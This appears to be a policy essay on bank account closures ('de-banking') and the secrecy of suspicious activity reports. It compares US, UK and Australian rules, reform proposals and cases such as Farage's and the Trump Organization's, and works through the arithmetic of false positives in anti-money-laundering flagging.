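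The Institute for Justice may try the courts instead. Its *Bank Account Closures* argues that compulsory reporting violates the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans against unreasonable searches, and invites people whose banks closed their accounts to come forward as possible clients. The firm would have to overcome a 1974 Supreme Court decision that upheld the cash reporting rules and a 1976 decision that customers have no protected privacy interest in a bank's own records. The best basis for a challenge is a separate opinion from 1974, in which two justices warned that a significant extension of the rules "would pose substantial and difficult constitutional questions". Anthony argues that inflation has caused such an extension without a vote.

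The main objection to a warrant rule is that police need evidence that a crime has probably taken place to get a warrant, and a bank is often the first to notice anything. If thirty people each pay $9,000 into one company's account, the cashiers can see the pattern but the police can't. ABA Banking Journal (2024), the American Bankers Association's magazine, quotes the head of the tax authority's criminal division as saying that bank data had helped win crime victims hundreds of millions of dollars in restitution. Anthony counters that bank reports prompted only 275 of the division's investigations in a year. Both can be true, since the data may help mostly in cases that began some other way, where investigators could perhaps have got a warrant. But both figures cover only one agency, so they don't show what the rest of law enforcement would lose.

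### Letting banks talk

A narrower reform would keep the reports but repeal the ban on telling the customer. Anthony wants Congress to do at least this and let each bank decide what it discloses. He would also let banks reveal what their supervisors tell them, which is confidential too. In 2022 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation sent banks private letters telling them to pause cryptocurrency business, and the letters became public only two years later. If a customer lost an account because of such a letter, the bank could not have told them why.

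Anthony's answer to the tipping-off problem, in *Fair Access to Banking* (2025), is that the government has yet to prove that SARs identify criminals effectively, and that most of them probably concern innocent people. Even if he is right about most reports, the damage comes from the minority that do concern criminals. His repeal list also includes two provisions that forbid bank staff to tell customers about certain subpoenas. A subpoena means that somebody is already investigating, so the argument about useless reports does not apply to it. (One of the two, section 1510 of the federal criminal code, also punishes people who bribe witnesses not to talk to investigators. Presumably he means to repeal only the part about banks.)

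Another weakness of optional disclosure is that a customer who got no answer could draw conclusions from the silence. Banks might also report less, because an employee who expects an angry customer at the counter has a reason not to file when in doubt. But the penalties for missing a report push banks towards filing, probably more strongly.

Anthony admits that banks would still have every incentive to close accounts, though customers would know why. He expects customers to avoid banks that stay silent anyway. That seems optimistic, since people choose a bank years before it closes their account and rarely ask how it treats the customers it drops. Congress has shown little interest in this reform. According to the Cato Institute's *Congress Dissects Debanking*, a House report on de-banking noted that banks may not tell customers about SARs but recommended no change to the Bank Secrecy Act.

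### A reason for every closure

In an American Banker opinion article, *Banks should be required to explain the reason for an account closure*, Pratt (2026) starts from the regulators' statement from the same month, which allows banks to explain a closure if they do not reveal a SAR. Pratt wants regulators to require the explanation. Mercer's bank would then have to give her some reason while keeping the report itself secret.

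Mercer's bank gave her a reason when it said the account no longer fitted its strategy, and a duty to state "a reason" would produce more letters like that one. The rule would need to be as specific as American credit law, and examiners would have to compare the letters with the banks' files. This is feasible because they already inspect closure procedures. Supporters can also answer the tipping-off objection better here than for a live account, because a closure letter already warns the customer. A launderer whose bank has just closed his account learns only a little more from a sentence about cash deposits.

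Governments and legislators elsewhere have proposed versions of this. The British government proposed requiring at least 90 days' notice and a clear written explanation before an account is closed, for new contracts from April 2026, according to Credit Strategy's *Government proposes new debanking rules*. A French bill would require banks to give customers written reasons within 15 days of a request and would stop them from closing accounts for being unprofitable. France's main banking trade body called the bill unconstitutional and incompatible with money laundering law, according to The Connexion's *Proposed law will stop French banks from closing accounts for no reason*. A Texas bill would require notice and a reason, but only from lenders chartered by the state, which excludes national banks.

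In the US Congress, the nearest equivalent is the Fair Access to Banking Act. As Anthony describes the previous Congress's version, a bank could refuse a customer only to comply with another law or because the customer failed a numerical risk standard, and it would have to justify the refusal in writing. The exception for complying with another law would cover many account closures that follow from money laundering rules. Penalties would include loss of deposit insurance. Many banks cannot legally operate without it, so a bank that wrongly dropped one customer might have to drop all its customers. In late April 2026, NASCUS's *Monitored Federal Legislation Report* (2026) still listed the current bill as only introduced.

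Cato opposes requiring banks to give reasons or to provide accounts. It objects to government control of banks and sees SAR secrecy as one instance of it. Pratt's proposal would do more than Anthony's for a customer who just wants to know what happened.

### A time limit on the secrecy

Secrecy could instead expire, as it does under American wiretap law. A judge must normally have the target notified within 90 days after the wiretap ends, but can postpone the notice if investigators show good cause. A similar rule for SARs might require a letter to the customer two years after the last report, unless a judge grants an extension. None of the SAR bills described above takes this approach.

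Sending these letters could endanger long investigations, because customers could learn something from not getting one. Take again the bank that closes 100 accounts, 40 of them after filing a report, and suppose that the police are investigating two of the 40. After two years, 38 customers receive letters and 62 do not. Two of those 62, about 3%, are under investigation, compared with 2% of the original 100. An innocent customer would learn almost nothing from not getting a letter, but a launderer who was sure that the bank had reported him could infer that the police had asked for more time.

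Lawmakers could reduce this risk with a longer period, but a letter that arrives after ten years is of little use. Ending secrecy when no investigation follows would require someone to know whether one has. In 2020 Congress ordered regular statistics on how often bank reports lead to investigations, arrests and convictions, but Anthony told the subcommittee in 2026 that the government had still not produced them. A wiretap belongs to one case and one judge, whereas officers from many agencies can search the SAR database, sometimes years later. Supporters could reply that secrecy should lapse unless an agency asks to keep it. That would save work, but it would also end secrecy for reports whose importance nobody had yet noticed.

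The letter would reach Mercer far too late to save the account, but it would still let her send in the insurance policy and correct a record that other agencies can read.

### No flying ban without a judge

Papers, Please! wants Congress to take the decision about who may fly away from the agencies. Under the Freedom to Travel Act, as Papers, Please!'s *“Freedom to Travel Act of 2021” introduced in Congress* describes it, an airline or federal agency could refuse a passenger on only three grounds:

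- the passenger has not paid the fare or met the airline's published conditions;
- the passenger refuses a search for weapons, explosives or incendiary devices;
- a court has ordered the refusal.

Under the bill, anyone whom an airline or agency refused on other grounds could have sued. The government could still have kept a No Fly List of people whom a court had barred from flying. The bill did not pass, and Papers, Please! (2025) asked members of Congress to reintroduce it.

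The ACLU, the best-known civil liberties group in this field, has asked only for a fair process, which would not have to include a criminal charge. After the San Bernardino attack of December 2015, its *Until the No Fly List Is Fixed* opposed using the list to take away further freedoms, such as buying a gun, before the government fixed the procedure for challenging it.

A rule that allowed a ban only after a criminal charge would miss real threats. Weeks before Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to blow up an airliner on Christmas Day 2009, his father warned the US embassy in Nigeria about him, but nobody had charged him with a crime. The bill's weapons search would not have been enough either, since he got his bomb through airport screening. Supporters can reasonably reply that he was a foreigner travelling on a US visa, which officials could have cancelled. They can also point out that the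 bill requires a court order, not a charge, so a judge could have acted on the father's warning within days.

The second reply makes the proposal workable but weakens it. British ministers needed a judge's permission for a control order, and AF still did not know the case against him. If an American judge heard only the government and applied the reasonable suspicion test, the judge would probably have approved the same ban on Khalid. The bill would help him only if the judge applied a higher standard or told him the essence of the case.

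### Less harm on secret grounds

The travel bill limits what the government may do to a person, which is a different reform from limiting what it may keep secret. The difference matters in cases like that of Kyle Horn, a precious-metals dealer in San Diego who is suing Bank of America. *Frozen or stolen?* (Place, 2026) reports that the bank closed his account with about $50,000 inside and had not released the money 18 months later. A full explanation would not by itself get Horn his money back.

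If a fraction $p$ of secret decisions are wrong and each wrong one does the person an amount of harm $V$, the average harm per decision is $p \times V$. Giving reasons lowers $p$, because people can point out mistakes. Where the reasons have to stay secret, lawmakers can still lower $V$. The two kinds of reform would treat Mercer and a launderer quite differently.

| Rule | What happens to Mercer | What a launderer gains |
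|---|---|---|
| The bank must give a specific reason but may close the account | She learns that her cash deposits are the problem, and may lose the account anyway | A description of the pattern that staff noticed |
| SARs stay secret, but the bank may not close an account merely because it has filed a certain number | She hears nothing, but somebody has to decide whether dropping her makes sense | More time with the account, while the police can watch it |
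| The limit for cash reports rises to $45,000 | Her deposits no longer look like structuring | Room to deposit more cash without an automatic report |

ABA Banking Journal maintains that the duty to file suspicious activity reports (SARs) is not itself the basis for ending customer relationships. If that is true, most banks would have nothing to change under a ban on closing accounts because of the number of SARs filed. But a bank faces a penalty if a customer it kept turns out to be a criminal. Unless Congress also protected banks that kept a reported account open in good faith, staff would probably go on closing accounts and write longer notes explaining why. Bank trade groups, in principles published by the Financial Services Forum, insist that each bank must remain free to make its own risk decisions.

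Tillis's draft would let banks close accounts only on listed grounds, according to Winston & Strawn's *Debanking Developments*. But those grounds include concern that a customer has broken the law, and the draft specifically names the Bank Secrecy Act, as Cato Institute's *Tillis Targets Debanking* notes. The draft would help Mercer more through its higher cash limit than through its fair access rule. A House bill of July 2026 takes a similar approach to fraud blocks. Banks would need objective indicators of fraud before delaying a cheque or wire transfer, and if they failed to give written notice, they could not charge an overdraft fee caused by the delay (Holland & Knight, 2026).

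A guaranteed basic account would limit the harm of a closure. EU law has given legal residents a right to one since 2014, though a bank must refuse if opening the account would breach money laundering rules. Cato objects that such guarantees turn banks into utilities. A basic account with low limits on cash and foreign transfers would be of little use to launderers, and it would let someone who had lost an ordinary account receive wages and pay rent. It would not do much for Mercer, because the EU right covers consumers, not businesses, and she needs a bank that will take $17,000 a week in cash.

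## How much silence the law requires of banks

SAR confidentiality did not stop Joan Mercer's bank from telling her that her cash deposits worried it. It is harder to tell whether banks in general stay silent because the law requires it, since a bank that prefers not to explain itself can send the same letter. But regulators in three countries have recently changed or restated the legal limits, and in a few cases a bank's reasons for staying silent have become public.

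### What American banks may say

On 2 September 2026 FinCEN and four agencies that supervise banks and credit unions issued a joint statement about talking to customers. The four are the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the National Credit Union Administration and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Commenters in a 2025 consultation on payment fraud had asked how much a bank could tell a customer whose transactions it might have to report.

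Under the agencies' regulation, a bank may not disclose a suspicious activity report (SAR) or anything that would reveal that one exists. But the ban does not cover "the underlying facts, transactions, and documents upon which a SAR is based", so a bank may discuss the dates, amounts and parties of a transaction with the customer who made it.

The agencies accept that a person familiar with the filing rules "may suspect or be able to deduce" from the underlying facts that a bank has filed a suspicious activity report (SAR). Disclosing those facts alone still does not count as revealing a SAR. A ban on disclosing anything that permits this inference seems unworkable, because it would rule out almost any honest explanation of why a bank distrusts a customer.

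The agencies list communications that would not typically reveal a SAR. A bank may:

- ask for information or documents in order to understand the customer relationship;
- ask about the purpose of a transaction or the source of the money;
- ask who is sending or receiving a transfer;
- tell a customer that a delay, a restriction or a closure may relate to suspected fraud or other suspicious activity;
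- tell a customer that it has rejected a deposit for that reason;
- warn a customer about fraud schemes, including ones the customer may have joined without knowing it;
- tell a customer about its policies and decisions, such as declining a transaction or closing an account.

The second item would have let an analyst ring Mercer and clear the matter up before anyone wrote a report.

The list is illustrative, and the agencies tell banks to judge each case separately. *Regulators Clarify*, an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that the statement creates no safe harbour, so an employee who misjudges a conversation cannot use the list as a defence. The firm still advises banks to rewrite scripts and closure notices that default to silence.

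The statement also does not require banks to explain their decisions. The agencies wrote that it changes no legal requirement and sets no new supervisory expectation. Consumer Finance Monitor, a legal blog, goes too far in suggesting that customers "may now be entitled" to a much more useful explanation. A bank could still send Mercer the letter about its strategy without violating the statement.

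FinCEN discussed the exclusion for underlying facts when it issued its confidentiality rule in December 2010, and in September 2025 it applied the same reasoning to sharing information with foreign banks. According to Morrison Foerster, that guidance allowed banks to share even alerts and investigative materials. American banks have therefore had room to explain closures for more than fifteen years. The commenters' question suggests that some of them honestly misread the rule, though others may have found the misreading convenient.

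### Two letters to Joan Mercer

Her bank could lawfully have sent her this:

> Dear Ms. Mercer,
>
> We plan to close your business account on February 26, 2027. For several years you have deposited between $8,000 and $9,000 in cash about twice a week. Banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, and we are concerned that you may be deliberately keeping your deposits below that amount. If there is another reason for the amounts, please write to us by January 29 with any supporting documents, and we will reconsider.

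It could not have sent her this:

> Dear Ms. Mercer,
>
> We are closing your business account on February 26, 2027. Our financial crime team has sent the Treasury two reports about your cash deposits, and our policy is to close any account after a second report.

The unlawful letter is less useful to Mercer than the lawful one. She would learn from it that she is in trouble but have nothing to answer, whereas a launderer would learn that the authorities have his name. With the lawful letter, she would know to look in the drawer under the till. A launderer would learn that staff had noticed deposits just under $10,000, which the FFIEC manual would have led him to expect.

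Some vaguer statements are riskier than they look. It is unlawful for a bank to tell a customer "We have not reported you to anyone," even when that is true. "Federal law prevents us from telling you why" is risky because the best-known federal law that would stop a bank from explaining a closure is the rule on suspicious activity reports (SARs), so the sentence strongly suggests that the bank filed one. It also falls outside the agencies' exclusion, because it isn't a fact about the customer's transactions. A bank is probably safer listing the customer's deposits than saying that the law prevents it from explaining.

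### Britain's duty to explain, and who falls outside it

Britain has gone further and made explanations compulsory. HM Treasury's *The Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025) took effect on 28 April 2026 and changed the rules on ending contracts for payment services, including ordinary bank accounts. Under the new regulation 51B, a bank that wants to close an account must give at least 90 days' notice. The notice must explain the reasons in a way "sufficiently detailed and specific" for the customer to understand them, so a sentence about the bank's strategy would not be enough. It must also tell the customer how to complain to the bank and, where the right exists, to the Financial Ombudsman Service.

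The duty covers only contracts made on or after 28 April 2026. For older contracts, regulation 51A keeps the previous rule, under which a bank can end the contract, if its terms allow, with two months' notice and without giving reasons. Long-standing customers therefore have weaker rights than new ones. Larger businesses can also agree that the duty won't apply to them, but a shop of Mercer's size could not, because the rules treat very small firms like consumers.

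Regulation 51C then removes the duty to send any notice at all in five situations:

- the bank cannot complete the customer checks that money laundering law requires;
- immigration law requires it to close the account;
- it has "reasonable grounds to suspect" that someone has used, is using or will use the service in connection with a serious crime;
- the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Treasury or a minister orders the closure;
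- it reasonably believes that the customer has probably committed an offence while supplying goods or services to someone else, and used the account in doing so.

Regulation 51D lets a bank skip the 90 days' notice for customers who abuse staff or who lied to get the account, but the bank must still send them reasons.

The third exception causes most of the harm. "Serious crime" here covers offences listed in the Serious Crime Act 2007, including money laundering, fraud and drug trafficking. British bank staff must report a customer when they know or suspect money laundering, or have reasonable grounds to. Anyone whom a bank reports on reasonable grounds therefore meets the test for the exception.

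In a narrow set of cases, an employee who suspects a customer on a hunch must report it, but the bank lacks the reasonable grounds it needs to skip the notice. Regulation 51B(4) then lets any conflicting legal requirement prevail "to the extent of the conflict", so the bank must send the notice and may leave out only what would tip the customer off.

According to HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum* (2025), an earlier draft of the rules let a bank skip the notice only if it reasonably believed that the service was linked to serious crime. Financial firms objected that this test was too hard to meet, given the lower thresholds in financial crime law, and the Treasury changed "belief" to "suspect". The change removed the duty to give notice when a bank suspects such a link but does not reasonably believe there is one.

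If Mercer's shop were in Leeds, the alert would concern something else, perhaps takings that look too large for a corner shop, because Britain has no automatic report at $10,000. What the bank could tell her would depend on why it wanted to close her account.

| Why the bank closes the account (contract made after 28 April 2026) | What it must send |
|---|---|
| The account loses money | Specific reasons, 90 days ahead |
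| Her opinions embarrass the bank | Specific reasons, 90 days ahead |
| She threatened a cashier | Specific reasons, without delay |
| The bank suspects, on reasonable grounds, that the cash is criminal | Nothing |

The reform is useful to customers whose bank had no legal excuse for silence, but the cases where a customer could correct the bank's factual mistakes are in the last row.

The notice requirement may also weaken the secrecy it was meant to respect. When every closure letter was vague, customers could infer almost nothing from one. Once most customers get three months' notice and a proper explanation, a customer whose account closes overnight can infer that one of five exceptions applies. Customers who have answered every identity question, have lawful immigration status and have heard nothing from any regulator can work out that the bank probably suspects a crime. Banks could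 avoid this by sending everyone a notice describing the transactions that worry them, since regulation 51C removes the duty to send one without forbidding it. But a bank that did so in an ongoing money laundering case might commit the tipping-off offence, and few will take that risk.

Evidence of the effects will take time, because only customers who opened an account and lost it within about seven months could have benefited by December 2026. The Treasury expects the change to cost the industry £76.1 million over ten years and has not put a money value on the benefit to customers.

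### Australia's narrower offence

Australia changed the ban itself. Its banks send suspicious matter reports to AUSTRAC, the country's financial intelligence unit and money laundering regulator. The old tipping-off offence covered disclosing that a report existed, as well as any information from which a customer could reasonably infer one, even if no investigation was harmed. Under the old law, an Australian bank that sent Mercer the lawful American letter would have run a real risk of committing an offence.

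Since 31 March 2025, Australia's tipping-off offence has applied only if the disclosure would or could reasonably be expected to prejudice an investigation. This moves Australia from a rule stricter than the American one to a rule close to the British one. The government mainly wanted to let companies share information for legitimate purposes, for instance within a corporate group or with an adviser.

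There is little public evidence so far that banks tell customers more than they did before the reform. As in Britain, a bank can seldom be sure that speaking to a customer is legally safe, and the reform lets it stay silent for any other reason.

| | What the bank may not tell the customer | What secrecy reform or guidance now makes it say |
|---|---|---|
| United States | That a SAR exists, or that none does | Nothing |
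| United Kingdom | Anything about a report or an investigation that is likely to prejudice an investigation | Specific reasons, for new contracts outside the exceptions |
| Australia | Report information that could reasonably be expected to prejudice an investigation | Nothing |

### Nigel Farage's file

In June 2023 Nigel Farage, the British politician who campaigned for Brexit, announced that his bank was closing his accounts and had given him no proper reason. The bank was Coutts, a private bank owned by NatWest. The BBC then reported that his wealth had fallen below the minimum that Coutts requires of its customers.

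Farage used his right under data protection law to ask for the information the bank held about him, and received about 40 pages. They included papers from a committee that weighed risks to the bank's reputation. The committee thought his publicly stated views were "at odds with our position as an inclusive organisation". According to the papers, he had long fallen short of the bank's commercial criteria, but his financial contribution was now enough to justify keeping him. The bank had decided to drop him as a customer when his mortgage ended.

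NatWest's chief executive, Alison Rose, resigned after admitting that she was the source of the BBC's story. Lawyers hired by NatWest concluded in October 2023 that the closure was lawful and made mainly for commercial reasons. Farage rejected their findings. NatWest apologised and settled with him in March 2025.

Coutts gave Farage a true reason but left out the one that would have embarrassed it. Tipping-off law played no visible part, and the bank could have told him everything in the papers he later obtained through a data request on the day it wrote to him. Such requests are good at exposing snobbery and political motives but much worse at testing a claim about financial crime, because they turn up only what staff wrote down, minus whatever the exemption for crime prevention covers. If a bank has reported a customer, it can leave out the pages about the report without saying so.

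It is also unclear how typical Farage's case was. The FCA asked banks and payment companies about account closures and reported in September 2023 that none had closed an account primarily over a customer's political views in the previous year. But the firms supplied those answers themselves, and Coutts said its reasons for closing Farage's account were mainly commercial, so the survey would probably have missed his case.

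### The Trump Organization and Capital One

In one American lawsuit, the bank does cite money-laundering concerns as its reason for closing accounts. Capital One closed the accounts of President Trump's family business and its affiliates in mid-2021. It closed more than 300 accounts according to Sweet (2026), in *Capital One had 300 Trump accounts — then its money-laundering team stepped in*, and roughly 385 according to Michigan Public's *Capital One says it closed Trump Organization accounts over money-laundering concerns* (2026). The account holders included a winery and a golf course developer, and had banked there for more than a decade. The companies sued in Florida in March 2025.

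The plaintiffs say Capital One wanted to distance itself from Trump after the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, and made up the money laundering explanation afterwards. Law360's *Trump Says Capital One Accounts Case Shouldn't Be Tossed* reports that they told the court in August 2026 that the bank had acted "for no reason other than politics". Their latest complaint relies on quotations from the bank's internal records, but large parts of the complaint are under seal, including a whole section on the supposed political trigger.

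Capital One says it closed the Trump Organization's accounts after "months of analysis and a careful review" by its anti-money-laundering team. Transaction patterns of a type flagged in federal guidance prompted the review, according to American Banker's *Capital One cites money laundering review in Trump-related suit* (2026). The bank says the companies have cherry-picked their quotations. Aaj News' *Capital One says it closed Trump Organisation's accounts after anti-money laundering probe* (2026) reports that the bank has never accused the Trump Organization of illegal money laundering. The bank gave the companies several months, with extensions, to find another bank. Michigan Public reports that the bank's filings suggest it never gave them a chance to answer its concerns.

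The companies also claim that the bank defrauded them by keeping quiet about its reasons. Capital One replies that it owed them no explanation, and that secrecy law would have barred it from disclosing its internal money laundering findings.

The first half of that reply is strong, because the contract let the bank close an account "at any time, for any or no reason and without notice", and the companies do not dispute the wording. The second half is weaker. The law would certainly have stopped the bank from disclosing a SAR, if there was one, or an internal paper that revealed one. But Capital One has now told a court, in public, that it closed the accounts for money laundering reasons after a review of transactions. The American ban has no expiry date and does not depend on harm to an investigation. If the bank could lawfully make that statement in July 2026, it could have made it to its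 customer in 2021. The bank draws much the same line in the lawsuit, where it wants the judge to keep part of one exhibit sealed under the Bank Secrecy Act while it argues the rest openly.

Neither side's public evidence establishes the motive. The dates fit both explanations, since a review lasting some months could have ended in mid-2021 whether or not the Capitol attack played a part. Both explanations could also be partly right. A political event can lead staff to look harder at a customer and find patterns that worry them. The money laundering reason would then be genuine, but the customer would still have lost the accounts because of politics.

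Judge Roy Altman dismissed an earlier version of the complaint in March 2026 but let the companies refile (Insurance Journal, *Trump Suit Against Capital One Dismissed But Can Be Refiled*, 2026). According to Michigan Public, he reasoned in part that a court generally cannot second-guess a bank's reason for closing an account under a clause like this one. Banking Dive counts two dismissed versions so far. If the third fails on the same ground, the case will end without a ruling on the bank's motive and with much of the evidence sealed.

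### What the Comptroller found

As president, Trump has also pursued the matter through Executive Order 14331, *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans*, signed in August 2025. It told the bank regulators to find institutions whose policies "require, encourage or otherwise influence" de-banking over political or religious beliefs or lawful business, according to Cooley's *OCC Releases Initial Findings From Debanking Review*. The September joint statement cites the order as one of its reasons. Regulators have since adopted rules that forbid them to press banks to drop customers over the customers' views, but the rules don't restrict the banks' own choices.

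The OCC carried out its part of the order by reviewing the nine largest national banks and published its report on 14 October 2026. The report drew on nearly 100,000 complaints and about 420,000 pages of bank documents, covering 2020 to September 2025. All nine banks had policies that may have led them to refuse or limit services because of customers' beliefs or lawful lines of business, according to *OCC Report Finds All Nine Largest National Banks Had Debanking Policies* (2026), a reprint of the agency's announcement. Those lines of business included coal, firearms, tobacco, detention centres and digital assets.

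The individual cases tell more than the policies do. Brown (2026), in *Top regulator says big banks rejected customers over politics*, describes several:

- PNC declined a credit line to a media company in 2021 after employees objected to its conservative owners. One wrote that their public views were "very contrary to PNC's beliefs/values".
- Capital One declined to serve organisations that support abortion rights, a public education group whose political arm had endorsed Democrats, and a gun rights organisation.
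- JPMorgan Chase repeatedly turned down a conservative retailer between 2021 and 2023, and employees later altered internal records to remove references to its politics.
- Bank of America tried to revive its relationship with a private prison customer after Trump returned to office, although the underlying risks had barely changed.

Mullick (2026), in *OCC says nine largest US banks engaged in debanking practices*, reports that a bank's payments subsidiary dropped a seller of Trump merchandise. The regulator announced no fines.

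There are reasons to discount some of this. The president who ordered the review is suing two of the nine banks, Capital One and JPMorgan Chase. Compliance Week's *Banking experts see Trump's fingerprints on OCC's 'debanking' report* (2026) reports that some experts saw political motives in the review. When the OCC published preliminary findings in December 2025, Georgetown University law professor Adam Levitin objected that they showed extra scrutiny of some industries but no refusals, and that everything the banks had done was legal, Banking Dive reported. The October cases do include refusals, but he may well be right about legality. Winston & Strawn's *OCC Releases Preliminary Findings From Debanking Investigation* criticizes the preliminary report for leaving out the regulators' own part in pressing banks to avoid these customers. Some examples are also weak. TD Bank worried about the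 views of an anti-immigration nonprofit that had applied for a pandemic loan, but the group withdrew because it did not qualify.

Even so, the cases do not all make the same party look good, which counts in the report's favour. An employee's written remark about beliefs and values is also hard to explain away. *OCC Comptroller Gould* (2026) reprints remarks in which Jonathan Gould, the head of the OCC, described the banks' procedures as "opaque bureaucracies" that let employees cut people off. The procedures were hardly opaque to his own staff, who had the banks' records.

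The cases show banks refusing customers for reasons the banks would not have wanted to put in a letter, but they show much less about SAR confidentiality. The bank kept the PNC remark from the media company out of ordinary reticence, and no statute required it to. The OCC warned that banks could use money laundering concerns as a "pretext" for turning away customers they disliked, but it accepted that such concerns can justify a refusal. It could not say how common political de-banking was or how much it harmed customers. The secrecy rules would make such a pretext easy to use, but nobody has yet shown how often banks use it.

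### What evidence would settle it

Whether the law causes the silence is the easier question to test, because the law has just changed. If American banks kept quiet out of fear of the SAR rule, their closure letters should start to mention transactions now that five agencies have told them they may. If banks keep citing strategy instead, their own preference is the better explanation. Examiners could compare a bank's letters from the summer of 2026 with those from the summer of 2027. Britain offers a cleaner comparison, because customers who opened accounts in the last weeks of April 2026 differ little from those who opened them in the first weeks of May. Any difference in what banks tell the two groups is probably due to the duty to explain.

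A bank's motive is harder to establish, and one customer's file will not usually reveal it. A busy company nearly always has some transactions that match a red flag, so a bank that wants to drop the company can find a true reason. A duty to state the facts would stop a bank from inventing suspicious deposits, since customers can check their own statements, but it would not stop the bank from noticing real ones only when it wants to drop the customer.

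If a bank notices problems more readily in customers it dislikes, the pattern shows up only when many files are compared. Suppose 1,000 customers' transactions set off the same alert, and 100 of those customers work in a trade that the bank's executives dislike. The bank closes 20 of those 100 accounts and 45 of the other 900, or 20% against 5%. Each of the 20 files contains a genuine money laundering concern. But if the bank had treated the disliked trade like everyone else, it would have closed about five of the 100 accounts, so roughly 15 customers lost theirs for some other reason.

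Some trades attract more dirty money than others, so an examiner would have to compare customers with similar cash volumes and histories as well as similar alerts. The examiner would also need to know the order of events, because an alert supports the bank if it came before an employee's email about the customer's politics, but supports the customer if it came after a request to look into them. Staff at JPMorgan altered records, so the examiner would want the dated originals.

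Estimating how many refusals were political would require a random sample of account closures, including those of customers who never complained. Only a regulator could do this, because it means reading the customers' files and seeing which of them the bank had reported. Bank supervisors may read suspicious activity reports (SARs), so SAR confidentiality is no obstacle. The complaints and policy papers that the OCC collected could show that political refusals happened, but not how many there were.

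## How often the decisions are wrong

Lord Hoffmann wrote that the figures matter, but nobody in the control order cases had any. Some figures exist for bank reports, watchlists and fraud flags, though few measure mistakes. These figures are easier to judge after working out how many mistakes even a good system would make.

### Why most flagged customers are probably innocent

In this invented example, a bank has 1,000,000 customers, and 1 in 1,000 launders money. Its software flags 90% of the launderers and only 2% of the innocent customers, which sounds accurate.

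- There are 1,000 launderers, and the software flags 900 of them.
- There are 999,000 innocent customers, and the software flags 19,980 of them.

So 20,880 customers have a flag, and about 4% of them are guilty. In general, if $b$ is the share of customers who launder money (the base rate), $s$ the share of launderers the software catches and $f$ the share of innocent customers it flags, then

$$\text{share of flagged customers who are guilty} = \frac{s\,b}{s\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

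The base rate matters enormously, and no bank knows its own.

| Launderers among the customers | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flagged customers who are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,000 | 19,800 | 31% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 19,980 | 4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 19,998 | 0.4% |

If 1 in 1,000 customers launders money, catching every launderer would raise the share of flagged customers who are guilty only from 4.3% to 4.8%. Cutting the share of innocent customers who are flagged from 2% to 0.2% would raise the guilty share to 31%, but a bank usually does that by setting stricter thresholds, and then it misses more launderers.

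Name matching against government lists has an even lower rate of true matches, because terrorists are much rarer than launderers. *Getting to Effectiveness*, a 2018 Bank Policy Institute survey of 19 American banks that screened transfers and accounts for people under US sanctions, found a median true-match rate of 0.00004%, or about 1 in 2.5 million. Some of the banks had found no true matches among their customers.

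### What an analyst can add

A flag has no effect on a customer until a person or a rule acts on it, and banks employ analysts to dismiss flags on innocent customers. Suppose, still with invented numbers, that the analysts dismiss 90% of the flagged innocent customers and mistakenly dismiss 20% of the flagged launderers. The bank then reports 720 launderers and 1,998 innocent people. About 26% of the reported customers are guilty, six times the share among flagged customers. The analysts would have to dismiss more than 96% of the innocent customers, without mistakenly dismissing any more launderers, for most of the reported customers to be guilty.

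In practice, analysts dismiss most alerts. The banks in the Bank Policy Institute survey reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed just over 640,000 suspicious activity reports (SARs), roughly one for every 25 alerts. One report can cover several alerts, so analysts may have dismissed a somewhat smaller share than this ratio implies. The ratio also can't be used to judge whether they dismissed the right ones.

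An analyst helps most by finding information the software didn't have. One who only rereads the same transactions will tend to make the same mistake. For example, an analyst could learn about Joan Mercer's insurance policy from a phone call, but not from rereading the transactions.

This matters for banks that close an account after a second suspicious activity report (SAR). The rule would be a good double check if the second review were independent of the first. The example below shows the same bank under two assumptions.

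| Stage | Launderers | Innocent customers | Share guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by software | 900 | 19,980 | 4% |
| Reported once | 720 | 1,998 | 26% |
| Reported twice, if the second review is a fresh test | 576 | 200 | 74% |
| Reported twice, if the second review repeats the first | 720 | 1,998 | 26% |

Real banks fall somewhere between the last two rows, and Mercer's case is very close to the bottom one. She keeps making the same deposits for the same reason between her first report and her second, and the analyst has the same records. A second review is most likely to clear customers whose odd transaction was a one-off, such as the sale of a house.

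### Why closing an account yields no feedback

A bank soon learns when its fraud filter makes a mistake, because customers call about legitimate card payments it declined and victims complain about fraudulent ones it let through. The bank can then adjust the filter.

A bank can't learn whether its suspicion was right by closing the account. A launderer takes his money to another bank, and so does Mercer, and the old bank sees no further transactions from either. It might learn something by keeping a random sample of suspect accounts open, but few compliance officers would agree to that.

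The police could tell a bank whether its reports were useful, but they seldom do. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that law enforcement agencies usually do not track this, which leaves FinCEN with little feedback to pass on. In March 2025 the IRS, whose criminal investigators are among the heaviest users of the reports, launched a scheme to give banks feedback on what they file. It also takes part in review teams in 94 federal court districts that meet regularly to pick out reports worth investigating.

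Without results, banks and examiners judge a report by how well staff wrote it. Bloomberg Law's *Making SARs More Effective* describes the usual tests, which include clear writing, a narrative covering who, what, why and where, and correctly ticked boxes. The report on Mercer could pass all of them. If her bank trains its adaptive software on the alerts that analysts chose to report, her case will count as a correct detection. The software then learns to predict what analysts will report and may never learn to identify who launders money.

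Filing is also getting cheaper. Thomson Reuters Institute's *More SARs, not better ones* predicts that AI agents will dramatically increase the number of reports, and argues for fixing how police use the reports first. AI could also make it cheaper to check innocent explanations, if banks chose to spend the savings on it.

### What becomes of the reports

American institutions filed 4.3 million SARs in fiscal year 2022 and 4.8 million in fiscal year 2025, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) gives a total of 4.1 million for calendar year 2025, of which banks, savings associations and credit unions filed 2.19 million. The totals probably differ mostly because of what each count includes, since continuing and amended reports add about 20%, according to Thomson Reuters Institute.

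Critics most often quote a figure of 4%. It comes from the Bank Policy Institute survey, in which the banks that kept track reported that police had followed up a median of 4% of their SARs with an inquiry. The figure dates from 2017 and covers a few large banks that belong to a lobby group with an interest in fewer filing duties. In June 2026, members of the House Financial Services Committee (2026) still applied it to the 4.8 million reports of 2025, "according to available information".

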